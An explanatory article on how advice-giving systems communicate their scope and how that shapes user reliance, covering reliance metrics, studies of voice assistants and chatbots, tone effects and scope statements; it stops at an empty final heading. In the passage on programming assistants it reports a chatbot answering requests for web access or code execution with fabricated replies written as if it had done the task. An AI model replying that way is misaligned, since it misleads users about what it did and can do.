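# How advice-giving systems communicate what they can and cannot do, and how this affects user reliance

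## Key concepts and how reliance is measured

An advice-giving system is software that recommends an answer or an action while a person keeps the final decision. Such systems are much older than chatbots. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. A physician typed in facts about a patient with a serious infection, and the program recommended antibiotics, but the physician could prescribe something else. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more, and it gives advice on almost anything a user types. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) put questions from the American law-school admission test to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Each reply recommended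 an option and gave a few sentences of reasoning, and the test-taker could still pick another option.

Both systems get some cases right and others wrong, but users cannot see the line between the two, called the system's error boundary. It helps them to know the system's scope, meaning the range of questions or tasks on which it performs well enough for people to rely on it. The description of a hospital program for infections roughly indicates its scope, but an empty chat box gives no such indication. Users instead get signals such as an accuracy figure in the product description, a disclaimer (a fixed notice, identical under every answer, that the system may be wrong), a phrase such as "I'm not sure", an explanation, or perhaps later news that the advice was bad. Any of these might help people tell good advice from bad, or might just lead them to follow more or less of all advice, good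 and bad alike. Distinguishing these effects requires some defined terms and simple arithmetic.

### Feedforward and feedback

The terms for the timing of signals come from two fields that use them differently. In interface design, Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* describes two gulfs between a person and a device. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make the device do what one wants. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what state the device is in and whether one's action achieved its goal. Norman calls information that helps with execution feedforward, a term from control theory, and information that helps with evaluation feedback. A thermostat he praises offers some of both on one small display, which shows the current temperature and a forecast that the room will reach the new setting in 20 minutes.

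Min and Xia (2025), in *Feedforward in Generative AI*, apply the distinction to chatbots. In most chat interfaces, users learn only from feedback, by submitting a request, looking at the response and trying again. Min and Xia's prototype shows an outline of the coming answer and a small map of its length while the user is still typing. For agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as buying tickets on the web, they propose a second cursor that marks where the agent will click next and that the user can drag elsewhere. They report no user tests of these design proposals.

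According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people in the field had assumed since MYCIN that expert systems must explain themselves, but had no theory of why users would want explanations. Expert-system researchers classified explanations by whether they came before or after the system's recommendation. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) call the first kind feedforward, such as an explanation of why a certain laboratory value matters, and the second feedback. They criticize earlier studies for having offered users little besides feedback.

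The two usages classify an explanation printed under a recommendation differently. By the expert-system definition it is feedback, because the program has already delivered its result. But the physician has not yet prescribed anything, so the explanation can still inform her decision. The simplest approach is to classify signals by what the user can still do when she receives them. Feedforward reaches her before she acts and describes what the system can do or is about to do, so it can affect whether she asks the system at all, or lets an agent proceed. Signals that accompany an answer can affect whether she follows it. Feedback in the everyday sense comes after the system has acted and mostly helps next time. It may be the system's own report of what it did, or outcome feedback, which shows whether a piece of advice turned out to be right. These can differ, since an agent can accurately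 report that it booked a flight even if it booked the wrong one.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the user follows the advice. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. They borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case, in which a customer distrusts her bank adviser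 but still concludes that the advice is the best she can get.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly led to disuse. These false alarms often occurred because designers had set the alarm without considering how rare the danger was.

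*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) equates misuse with over-reliance and disuse with under-reliance, the terms researchers now use for AI advice. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, or no better than the answer one already had. For example, a programmer over-relies when she accepts generated code with a security hole that she had the expertise to catch. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have improved one's answer. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, case by case.

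Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See add that trust should also be specific, attaching to particular functions rather than to the machine as a whole. For example, a chatbot might be right every time on grammar but only 40 per cent of the time on tax. A user who asks about both equally often and expects it to be right 70 per cent of the time on each has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but she trusts it too little on grammar and too much on tax. Confidence calibration, by contrast, is a property of the model, and is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

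### The two-stage experiment

A participant who gives the correct answer after seeing correct advice may have followed the advice or may have known the answer anyway. To separate these cases, Schemmer and colleagues use a design from older research on human advisers, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. The first answer shows what she would have done without help. They exclude cases where the first answer already agrees with the advice, because following the advice and sticking to one's own view would look the same.

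Bo and colleagues used the design to test three ways of curbing over-reliance on an LLM. In their labels for the four remaining outcomes, advice is "helpful" if adopting it would improve on the first answer.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice | PL (positive LLM reliance) | NS (negative self-reliance): under-reliance |
| Unhelpful advice | NL (negative LLM reliance): over-reliance | PS (positive self-reliance) |

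Counting the cases in each cell gives three measures:

Relative LLM reliance: RLR = PL / (PL + NS)

Relative self-reliance: RSR = PS / (PS + NL)

Appropriate reliance ratio: ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

RLR is the share of helpful advice that users follow, and RSR is the share of unhelpful advice that they reject. ARR compares RLR with 1 − RSR, the share of unhelpful advice that users follow. An ARR of 1 means that they follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, as they would if they decided by coin toss. A value above 1 means that they follow helpful advice more often than unhelpful advice. If the value is below 1, they follow unhelpful advice more often and would do better to reverse their choices.

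The first two measures go back to Schemmer and colleagues, whose participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With only two options, anyone who disagreed with wrong advice had to be right. Bo and colleagues used admission-test questions with five options, so a participant and the LLM could give different wrong answers. They count a participant who then keeps her own wrong answer as correctly self-reliant, because switching to the LLM's answer would not have made her right. A high RSR on such a test therefore does not guarantee many right answers.

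Numerical estimates need another measure, because people often move part of the way. Weight of advice records how far:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from an initial guess toward the advice. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, sees an advised figure of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means she kept her guess, 1 means she adopted the advice in full, and a negative value means she moved away from the advice. The formula doesn't include the true count, so it measures influence without showing whether that influence was good. Inaccurate advice can still help. If the jar holds 403 chickpeas, 300 is a poor estimate but still an improvement on 200.

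To turn weights back into a yes-or-no measure of reliance, the researcher has to pick a threshold, and the choice can greatly change the result. Bo and colleagues counted 79.7 per cent of their estimation trials as reliance when the weight had to exceed 0.01, but 32.7 per cent when it had to exceed 0.99, which means near-total adoption of the advice. The formula can also produce extreme weights when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped such outliers from their analysis of the weights.

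### Following less advice and judging it better

Suppose a group of users receives 100 pieces of helpful advice and 100 pieces of unhelpful advice. At first they follow 60 of the helpful pieces and 50 of the unhelpful ones. After the designers add an intervention, such as a warning, the users follow 48 helpful pieces and 40 unhelpful ones. The table compares this result with two other hypothetical ones. A correct decision means following helpful advice or rejecting unhelpful advice (PL + PS).

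| | Helpful followed | Unhelpful followed | RLR | RSR | ARR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 110 |
| After the warning | 48 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Better discrimination | 58 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.93 | 128 |
| Almost no reliance | 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 105 |

The warning has made these users follow less advice without making them better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful. They follow a fifth less of each kind, rejecting ten more unhelpful pieces and twelve more helpful ones. ARR therefore stays at 1.2, and correct decisions fall from 110 to 108. In a study that measured only over-reliance, the warning would look like a success, because over-reliance fell from 50 cases to 40.

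Whether such a cut does harm depends on the mix of advice. With 150 unhelpful pieces and the same 100 helpful ones, the same warning would raise correct decisions from 135 to 138. In general, a uniform cut increases correct decisions only if the ratio of unhelpful to helpful pieces exceeds the ARR, which is 1.2 in this case. Blanket caution is therefore the right policy when the system is bad enough, although it makes users no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful. Experimenters usually fix the mix (Bo and colleagues served good and bad advice at equal rates), so a gain or loss in accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to a product.

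The last row shows how ARR can mislead. Users who follow almost no advice can reach a ratio of 2 and still make fewer correct decisions than they did at the start. This happens because a ratio of two small rates can easily be large. ARR is therefore best read with RLR and RSR.

### Why trust questionnaires cannot stand in for behaviour

A questionnaire takes less effort than measuring behaviour. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested how closely questionnaire answers match behaviour. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict which of 15 students would graduate and which would drop out. A simulated AI system gave a prediction for each student and was right about 11. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. Their trust scores correlated at only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the system,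 so trust accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. Among those who answered in two stages, trust scores also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched to the system's answer. The two behavioural measures, agreement and switching, correlated with each other at 0.70. People who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the system no less than others did.

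The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues also shows a gap between reported trust and behaviour. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict on a hotel review, participants followed 38.9 per cent of the helpful advice, compared with 29.6 per cent without highlighting. Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without it on a seven-point scale. The change in behaviour only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, so it is modest evidence, but a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have missed it.

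*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, cites a validated 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers altered how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely, which in Lee and See's scheme is the step before relying. The review nevertheless concludes that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgment. This would be true even if trust scores tracked reliance exactly. The users in the table follow 110 pieces of advice at the start, and 88 both after the warning and with better discrimination. Their trust scores would therefore fall by the same amount in both cases, even though they make 108 correct decisions after the warning and 128 with better discrimination.

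Behavioural measures also have problems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to do it. Ten use a measure that includes the participant's first answer, given before seeing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues do. Another ten take what the review calls the traditional view and compare only the advice with the final answer. This approach counts participants as over-reliant even if they were already wrong and the system only confirmed their answer, so rates of over-reliance from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

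The two-stage design may also change the behaviour it measures. Bo and colleagues chose it because participants who see the advice immediately have less reason to engage with the question, which can inflate over-reliance. But when Spillner and colleagues compared the two designs directly, people who had to answer first accepted wrong advice more often. The results might differ partly because participants had money at stake in the study by Bo and colleagues but not in the one by Spillner and colleagues. Until the disagreement is resolved, two-stage figures are safer for comparing conditions within one experiment than for estimating how often people over-rely in daily life.

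All of these ratios also require someone to sort the advice into helpful and unhelpful. That works for admission tests and estimation tasks with jars of chickpeas, but it works badly for many questions people now ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or how to treat a friend. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. It instead studies how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasons match their own to different degrees. Raees and Papangelis also find that measures for open-ended generated output are largely unexplored. Most experiments on reliance use questions with an answer key, and 20 of the 22 in their review used lay participants.

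## What users assume when a system's scope is unclear

First-time users of a chatbot have to guess what it can and cannot do. Interviews, chat logs and experiments suggest a rough sequence. Users start with the expectations they have of a human conversation partner, and treat the style of the replies as evidence of ability. They try a few requests and soon settle into a pattern of use, which they may keep even if their guess was wrong. With the voice assistants of the 2010s, this mostly led people to give up on tasks. With chatbots that answer almost anything, it can lead people to accept far more of the answers than they should.

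### Expectations borrowed from human conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because each speaker assumes the other is cooperating. In The Conversation's *The unspoken rule of conversation*, a linguist applies this principle to chatbots. People learn to cooperate in conversation as children, and the habit is hard to drop when the other party is a program. In Grice's account, part of the habit is expecting speakers not to assert things without evidence. This works reasonably well among people, because a stranger who doesn't know the way to the station usually says so, and a direct answer is therefore a sign that she knows. A user who expects the same of a chatbot will treat any answer as a sign that her question was within its scope.

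She may also expect abilities that any human helper with a computer would have, such as opening a link or remembering yesterday's conversation. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such expectations in 11,429 conversations about Python programming with a free chatbot, held between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot could only take in and produce text, and it had no web access, could not run code and kept no memory of earlier sessions. In 450 of the conversations, about 4 per cent, the user wrote a prompt that relied on one of these abilities or a similar one, for example by pasting a web address and asking for the data there.

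That figure is only a rough guide to how many people misunderstood the chatbot. Some users may have been testing it with requests they expected to fail. Other misunderstandings may have been missed, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only eight kinds that show up clearly in writing. If a user silently assumes that an answer comes from the official documentation, the log won't show it. The chatbot's replies often did little to correct the mistake. It openly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations, and some of its other replies were fabrications, written as if it had done what the user asked. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, but this varies with the product, version and subscription, so an assumption that is right in one chat box can be wrong in another that looks the same.

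Users only partly treat a system as they would a person. In a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, participants put more effort into a conversation, and reacted more assertively to an assertive reply, when they believed that their partner was human. Users start with what they expect of a person, and how they apply those expectations depends on how the interaction goes.

### Voice assistants and disuse

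For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people between November 2014 and February 2015 who had regularly used one of the first widely used voice assistants for at least a month. Ten used Apple's Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two of them used both Siri and Google Now. Half said outright that they did not know what their assistant could do. Some of them found the possibilities overwhelming, while others assumed that it could do very little. One Google Now user complained, "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost."

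Most users began by speaking in ordinary sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then cut their requests down to keywords until one worked. They also expected the assistant to follow a conversation. A person who has just reported today's weather understands the question "what about tomorrow?", but Siri offered one user a web search for those words.

Jokes made the mismatch worse. All but one of the participants began by playing with their assistant, often looking for the humorous replies its developers had scripted for particular phrases. The jokes encouraged people to explore, but users with little technical knowledge also took them as evidence of social intelligence and a grasp of context, as they would in a person. One woman was surprised that her serious requests kept failing, because Siri had "nailed the jokes". The Google Now users saw their assistant as a voice-operated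 search tool without much personality. None of them called it "he" or "she", and Luger and Sellen judged these users' expectations to be more accurate. There were only five such users, two of whom also used Siri, so this is only a hint that a plainer style helps.

Users then tested their assistants, and in most cases two to six failures on an important task settled their expectations. One woman said "I gave it the benefit of the doubt" before she concluded that Siri was always going to be "rubbish". Another user tried several times to get Siri to book cinema tickets and then stopped asking. Several refused to let their assistant place a phone call because it might ring the wrong person. Most users ended up giving their assistants simple jobs, such as setting alarms and reminders or checking the weather. Nearly all were unsure whether the software could learn, so they had little reason to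 try again later.

Two participants who had strong practical reasons to make Siri work instead read up on its features and tested it systematically. One told it who his parents were and then asked it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. He later attempted more complex tasks than anyone else in the group. People with more technical knowledge expected less at the start and were more forgiving, whereas those with less often blamed themselves when a request failed.

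The sample was small, mostly male and almost entirely British. It included only people who still considered themselves regular users, so the interviews may well understate how common it was to abandon an assistant altogether. Some of the giving up was sensible, because the assistants were bad at many things. A user who stops asking an assistant to book cinema tickets is not under-relying on it if it cannot book them. Giving up becomes disuse when a user generalises from one failed task to others that would have worked, or avoids a task long after an update has fixed it. Unclear scope encourages both, because users who cannot see why a request failed do not know which other tasks are affected or whether the problem will last.

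### Why fluent answers shift the risk towards over-reliance

The old assistants failed visibly. They misheard words or fell back on a page of search results, which every participant regarded as a failure. A chatbot built on a large language model seldom fails this way. It produces a well-written answer to nearly any question, and a wrong answer reads much like a right one, so users learn much less about the system's scope by trying a few requests.

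Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gets 30 per cent of requests wrong. If every error is obvious, a user who makes ten requests has a 97 per cent chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If she notices only one error in ten, she sees a failure on just 3 per cent of requests, and her chance of noticing any in ten attempts drops to 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The error rate is the same, but about three in four such users would finish their trial believing that the assistant had made no mistakes.

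Experimental evidence suggests that people notice flaws in the text of an answer more readily than errors of fact. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 604 people eight difficult two-option factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right and, independently, half contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. Participants chose the same option as Theta 85 per cent of the time when its answer was consistent and 62 per cent when it was contradictory. Whether the answer was right made no reliable difference. If anything, participants agreed more with wrong answers (80 per cent) than with right ones (71 per cent), perhaps because some wrong answers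 matched what they already believed.

Users may also be satisfied with a poor result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched cars with either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those with the language model reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate. A plausible wrong answer gives a car buyer no sign that the tool has failed, unlike the Siri user who ended up typing the request herself.

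Under-reliance persists, however. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each alongside a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web or consult other chatbots. The best predictor of whether they agreed with the chatbot was their guess about its scope, measured by how difficult they thought the question was for it. This predicted agreement more strongly than whether the answer was right. Participants who thought a question too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. They rated difficulty after answering, so some may have rated a question as hard because they had already decided to reject the chatbot's answer.

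The same experiment suggests that people already have settled habits for using chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages the 199 participants opened. Of these, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked answers less, and whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on checking. Some people trust or distrust chatbots whatever the answer, which doesn't help them tell good answers from bad.

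### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have guessed wrong, answered correctly or admitted not knowing. Most reliance experiments cannot measure how often people would have admitted not knowing, because participants have to choose an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer.

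The six questions concerned visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that written sources online rarely mention so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer, which it almost always did. Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the model's answer was a 2007 Fiat 500, which it described as a notable part of her practical and resourceful nature. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer with or without this advice. They counted blank replies as "I don't know" and even tentative guesses, such as "green?", as answers.

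In experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, participants with access to the model decided for each question whether to see its answer. In experiment 4, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in experiments 2, 3 and 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table gives the share of questions in each category. Marcoccia and colleagues break down accuracy by experiment only for experiments 2, 3 and 4.

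| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
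| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses in every experiment, including the one in which nobody had asked for the advice. Without money at stake, people with the AI gave right answers about a third as often as people without it (9.2 against 27.5 per cent). They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. People with the AI were also far more confident. In Experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, it averaged 75.9 on a 100-point scale with the AI and 29.6 without it, compared with 73.5 and 37.7 when money was at stake.

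Money made people somewhat more careful. With money at stake, participants who could choose whether to see advice asked for it on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in experiment 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in experiment 3. Accuracy among people with the AI rose by five to seven percentage points. In experiment 2, where participants read the payment rule only once, money had no significant effect on how often they declined to answer. In experiments 3 and 4, which repeated the rule beside every question, people with the AI declined about six percentage points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI advice was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. Money and advice seemed to act separately, and advice had a much larger effect.

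Saying "I don't know" less often with the AI cost participants money, since that answer carried no penalty under the payment rule. At the rates in experiment 3, a typical participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

The scoring rule also matters for explaining why people stopped declining to answer. Since a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only if one is more than 50 per cent sure. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But the confidence figures also fit another explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and the advice lifts people's confidence above it. Someone who is 73.5 per cent sure should answer under this rule, and her mistake is being so sure. These figures are averages from a single experiment, and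 the researchers leave the mechanism open. The mechanism matters in practice because raising the stakes should help if the threshold has dropped, whereas people who are wrongly confident need to learn that the system is unreliable on this kind of question.

These experiments do not show how accurate AI advice usually is, or whether access to it makes people less accurate overall, because the researchers chose questions that the model had answered incorrectly. When they put the same questions to three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others, and people who deferred to those models would have done much better. The experiments also had no condition with good advice, so they measure only over-reliance and cannot show whether participants would have told good advice from bad. It is also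 unknown whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when advice is usually right.

Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and they saw no sign that these questions fell outside its scope. Someone whose chatbot is usually right may therefore be making a reasonable bet when she follows it on a film question she cannot answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was wrong. That is true of the result, but not necessarily of the decision to follow the advice.

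### Tone as a cue to competence

Without such a sign, people may judge an answer by its tone. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested whether a conversational tone makes false information more believable. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. According to McVerry's (2026) account for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, each participant sent the assistant one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

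It is less certain why the conversational tone increased trust. In the journal abstract, Liao and Sundar write that the tone weakened a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they attributed the higher trust to social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Both explanations fit the idea that users borrow expectations from human conversation.

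The experiment also tested ways to counteract the tone. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had an optional button for checking the answer, a third had to press such a button before continuing, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who used the button, and nearly half did so when it was optional. Because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the results cannot show whether checking would have preserved trust in a true answer. The experiment also measured how credible people found the information, not whether they relied on it.

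Yazan and colleagues measured behaviour, using a chatbot that gave wrong answers half the time. Each participant saw either a neutral or a warm version of the same content. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. It roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), as did the effect on all answers together (p = 0.077). This looks like a general increase in agreement, the opposite of the effect of a blanket warning that makes people follow less advice, whether right or wrong.

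Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even for the questions the chatbot got wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The contrast between the two styles was also modest. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, already above the midpoint.

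Style might also influence whether people check an answer. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people search for health information with one of two personas that differed in warmth and formality. The persona affected how often people used the source pages, and the effects on checking also depended on how well users understood health information. With so few participants, the result is a better reason to run a larger study than to choose a particular style. Yazan and colleagues tested 199 participants and found no effect of warmth on whether people opened other pages.

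### Presenting a model as a companion

People also form expectations from what they hear about a system before using it. Chen and colleagues made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. In a first experiment, 470 people rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, using a seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups, one of which watched no video. The effect appeared again nine months later among the 604 people who answered questions with Theta's help.

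The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but it did not make them trust the models more. In the first experiment, people who had seen it trusted the models' output less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 on a seven-point scale). In the second, the videos made no significant difference to overall reliance, although the researchers had expected one. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video and 75.8 per cent after no video. On this evidence, calling a model a companion changes what people believe about it without changing how often they follow it on factual questions. The experiment tested a single short video just before a low-stakes quiz, so it is weak evidence about people who turn to a chatbot for emotional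 support over several months.

The machine video had one effect on behaviour. After watching it, people agreed with Theta's contradictory answers only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all groups, while their agreement with consistent answers did not fall. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy scepticism. It may be, but contradictory answers in their experiment were right as often as consistent ones, so rejecting more of them would not have made anyone more accurate. The same habit could be useful outside the laboratory, where a contradiction is more likely to point to an error.

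### The backing of an organisation

A chatbot on an airline's website also carries the airline's name, so visitors can reasonably assume that it knows the airline's rules and that the airline stands behind its answers. Blanchard and colleagues call such systems organisation-backed AI advisors, and reviewed 18 studies for evidence of how people respond when such advice is wrong. They distinguish reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). A sceptical customer may still not check an answer, or may check it and miss the error.

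The review's main finding is that direct evidence on organisation-backed advisors is rare. Most of the studies come from related settings such as quizzes, search tasks and simulated medical advice. Nearly all measured reliance, but few measured scepticism itself. Blanchard and colleagues describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied. An organisation's name could plausibly make people less careful, but the review includes no experiment that shows this.

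The nearest evidence concerns signs of expertise. In Ou, Ho and Wijaya's *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, a chatbot corrected false claims about meat grown from animal cells. When the correction presented two sides, participants found it more credible from a chatbot with strong expertise cues than from one with weak cues. The study measured the credibility of corrections to false claims, so it does not show that people would follow an expert-looking chatbot when it is wrong. Degachi and colleagues, however, cite a study by Luce Lupetti and colleagues in which users were less likely to describe an agent as competent if its recommendations referred to health professionals at a local hospital. They suggest that the references may have made the agent look like the professionals' subordinate.

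In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. The customer had therefore correctly assumed that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, even though the advice was wrong.

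Organisations also shape expectations through advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company may warn that its chatbot can make mistakes while marketing it as reliable or already vetted, which encourages customers to treat its answers as if they had been checked.

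## Information about scope and accuracy given before use

Before users ask their first question, designers can give them better evidence of what a system can do than a friendly tone or a brand name. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, sets out 18 guidelines for designers. The first two, which apply at this stage, are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. Designers can do this in several ways, and each lets the user infer something different. The examples below are for an imaginary chatbot that answers tax questions.

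| Form | Example | What the user can infer |
|---|---|---|
| List of functions | "Answers questions about personal and business tax" | Which questions she can ask, but not how good the answers will be |
| Overall accuracy | "Right 84% of the time" | Whether following every answer would beat her own judgment |
| Accuracy by type of task | "95% on income tax, 40% on other taxes" | Which answers to follow, if she can tell what type her question is |
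| Worked examples | One question it got right and one it got wrong | A possible pattern, which she has to guess from a few cases |
| Known errors | "Often applies last year's thresholds" | What to check, and perhaps how to correct it |
| Preview | An outline of the coming answer, or a mark on the button an agent will press next | Whether the system has understood this particular request |

A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes helps users less than any of these, because they can't tell from it where or how often the chatbot is wrong.

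### What a scope statement is worth

Suppose that 80 of every 100 questions are about income tax, which is inside the chatbot's scope. The chatbot gets 95 per cent of those right but only 40 per cent of the other 20, so it is right on 84 questions overall (76 + 8). A user working alone would get 70 per cent of each kind right.

| Policy | Right inside scope (of 80) | Right outside scope (of 20) | Total |
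|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the chatbot | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Always follow it | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Follow it only inside its scope | 76 | 14 | 90 |

If a user knows only that the chatbot is right 84 per cent of the time overall, her best policy is to follow every answer, because she would be right only 70 per cent of the time alone. But on questions outside the chatbot's scope, she then gets six fewer right than she would have alone. If she learns that the chatbot is reliable on income tax and unreliable on everything else, she can reach 90 per cent by following it only on income tax. She can do this without being given any accuracy figures and without any improvement in the chatbot.

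The gain depends on how well she can sort her questions. Let *s* be the share of outside-scope questions that she rightly answers herself, and *f* the share of inside-scope questions that she wrongly answers herself. She gains 30 percentage points on each of the former and loses 25 on each of the latter, so:

Accuracy (per cent) = 84 + 6s − 20f

With perfect sorting (s = 1, f = 0), she gets 90 per cent right. If she catches every outside-scope question but also answers 30 per cent of the inside-scope ones herself, she is back at 84 per cent. If she cannot tell the two apart and answers half of each herself, she drops to 77 per cent, which is worse than following the chatbot on every question. A vague statement such as "less reliable on complex questions" could therefore do harm, because it encourages her to answer some questions herself without helping her identify which ones.

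The user's own ability also matters. If she would get only 30 per cent of the questions outside the chatbot's scope right, she should follow the chatbot even there, because it gets 40 per cent right. A scope statement written for accountants may therefore be wrong for their clients.

### Preparing users for mistakes

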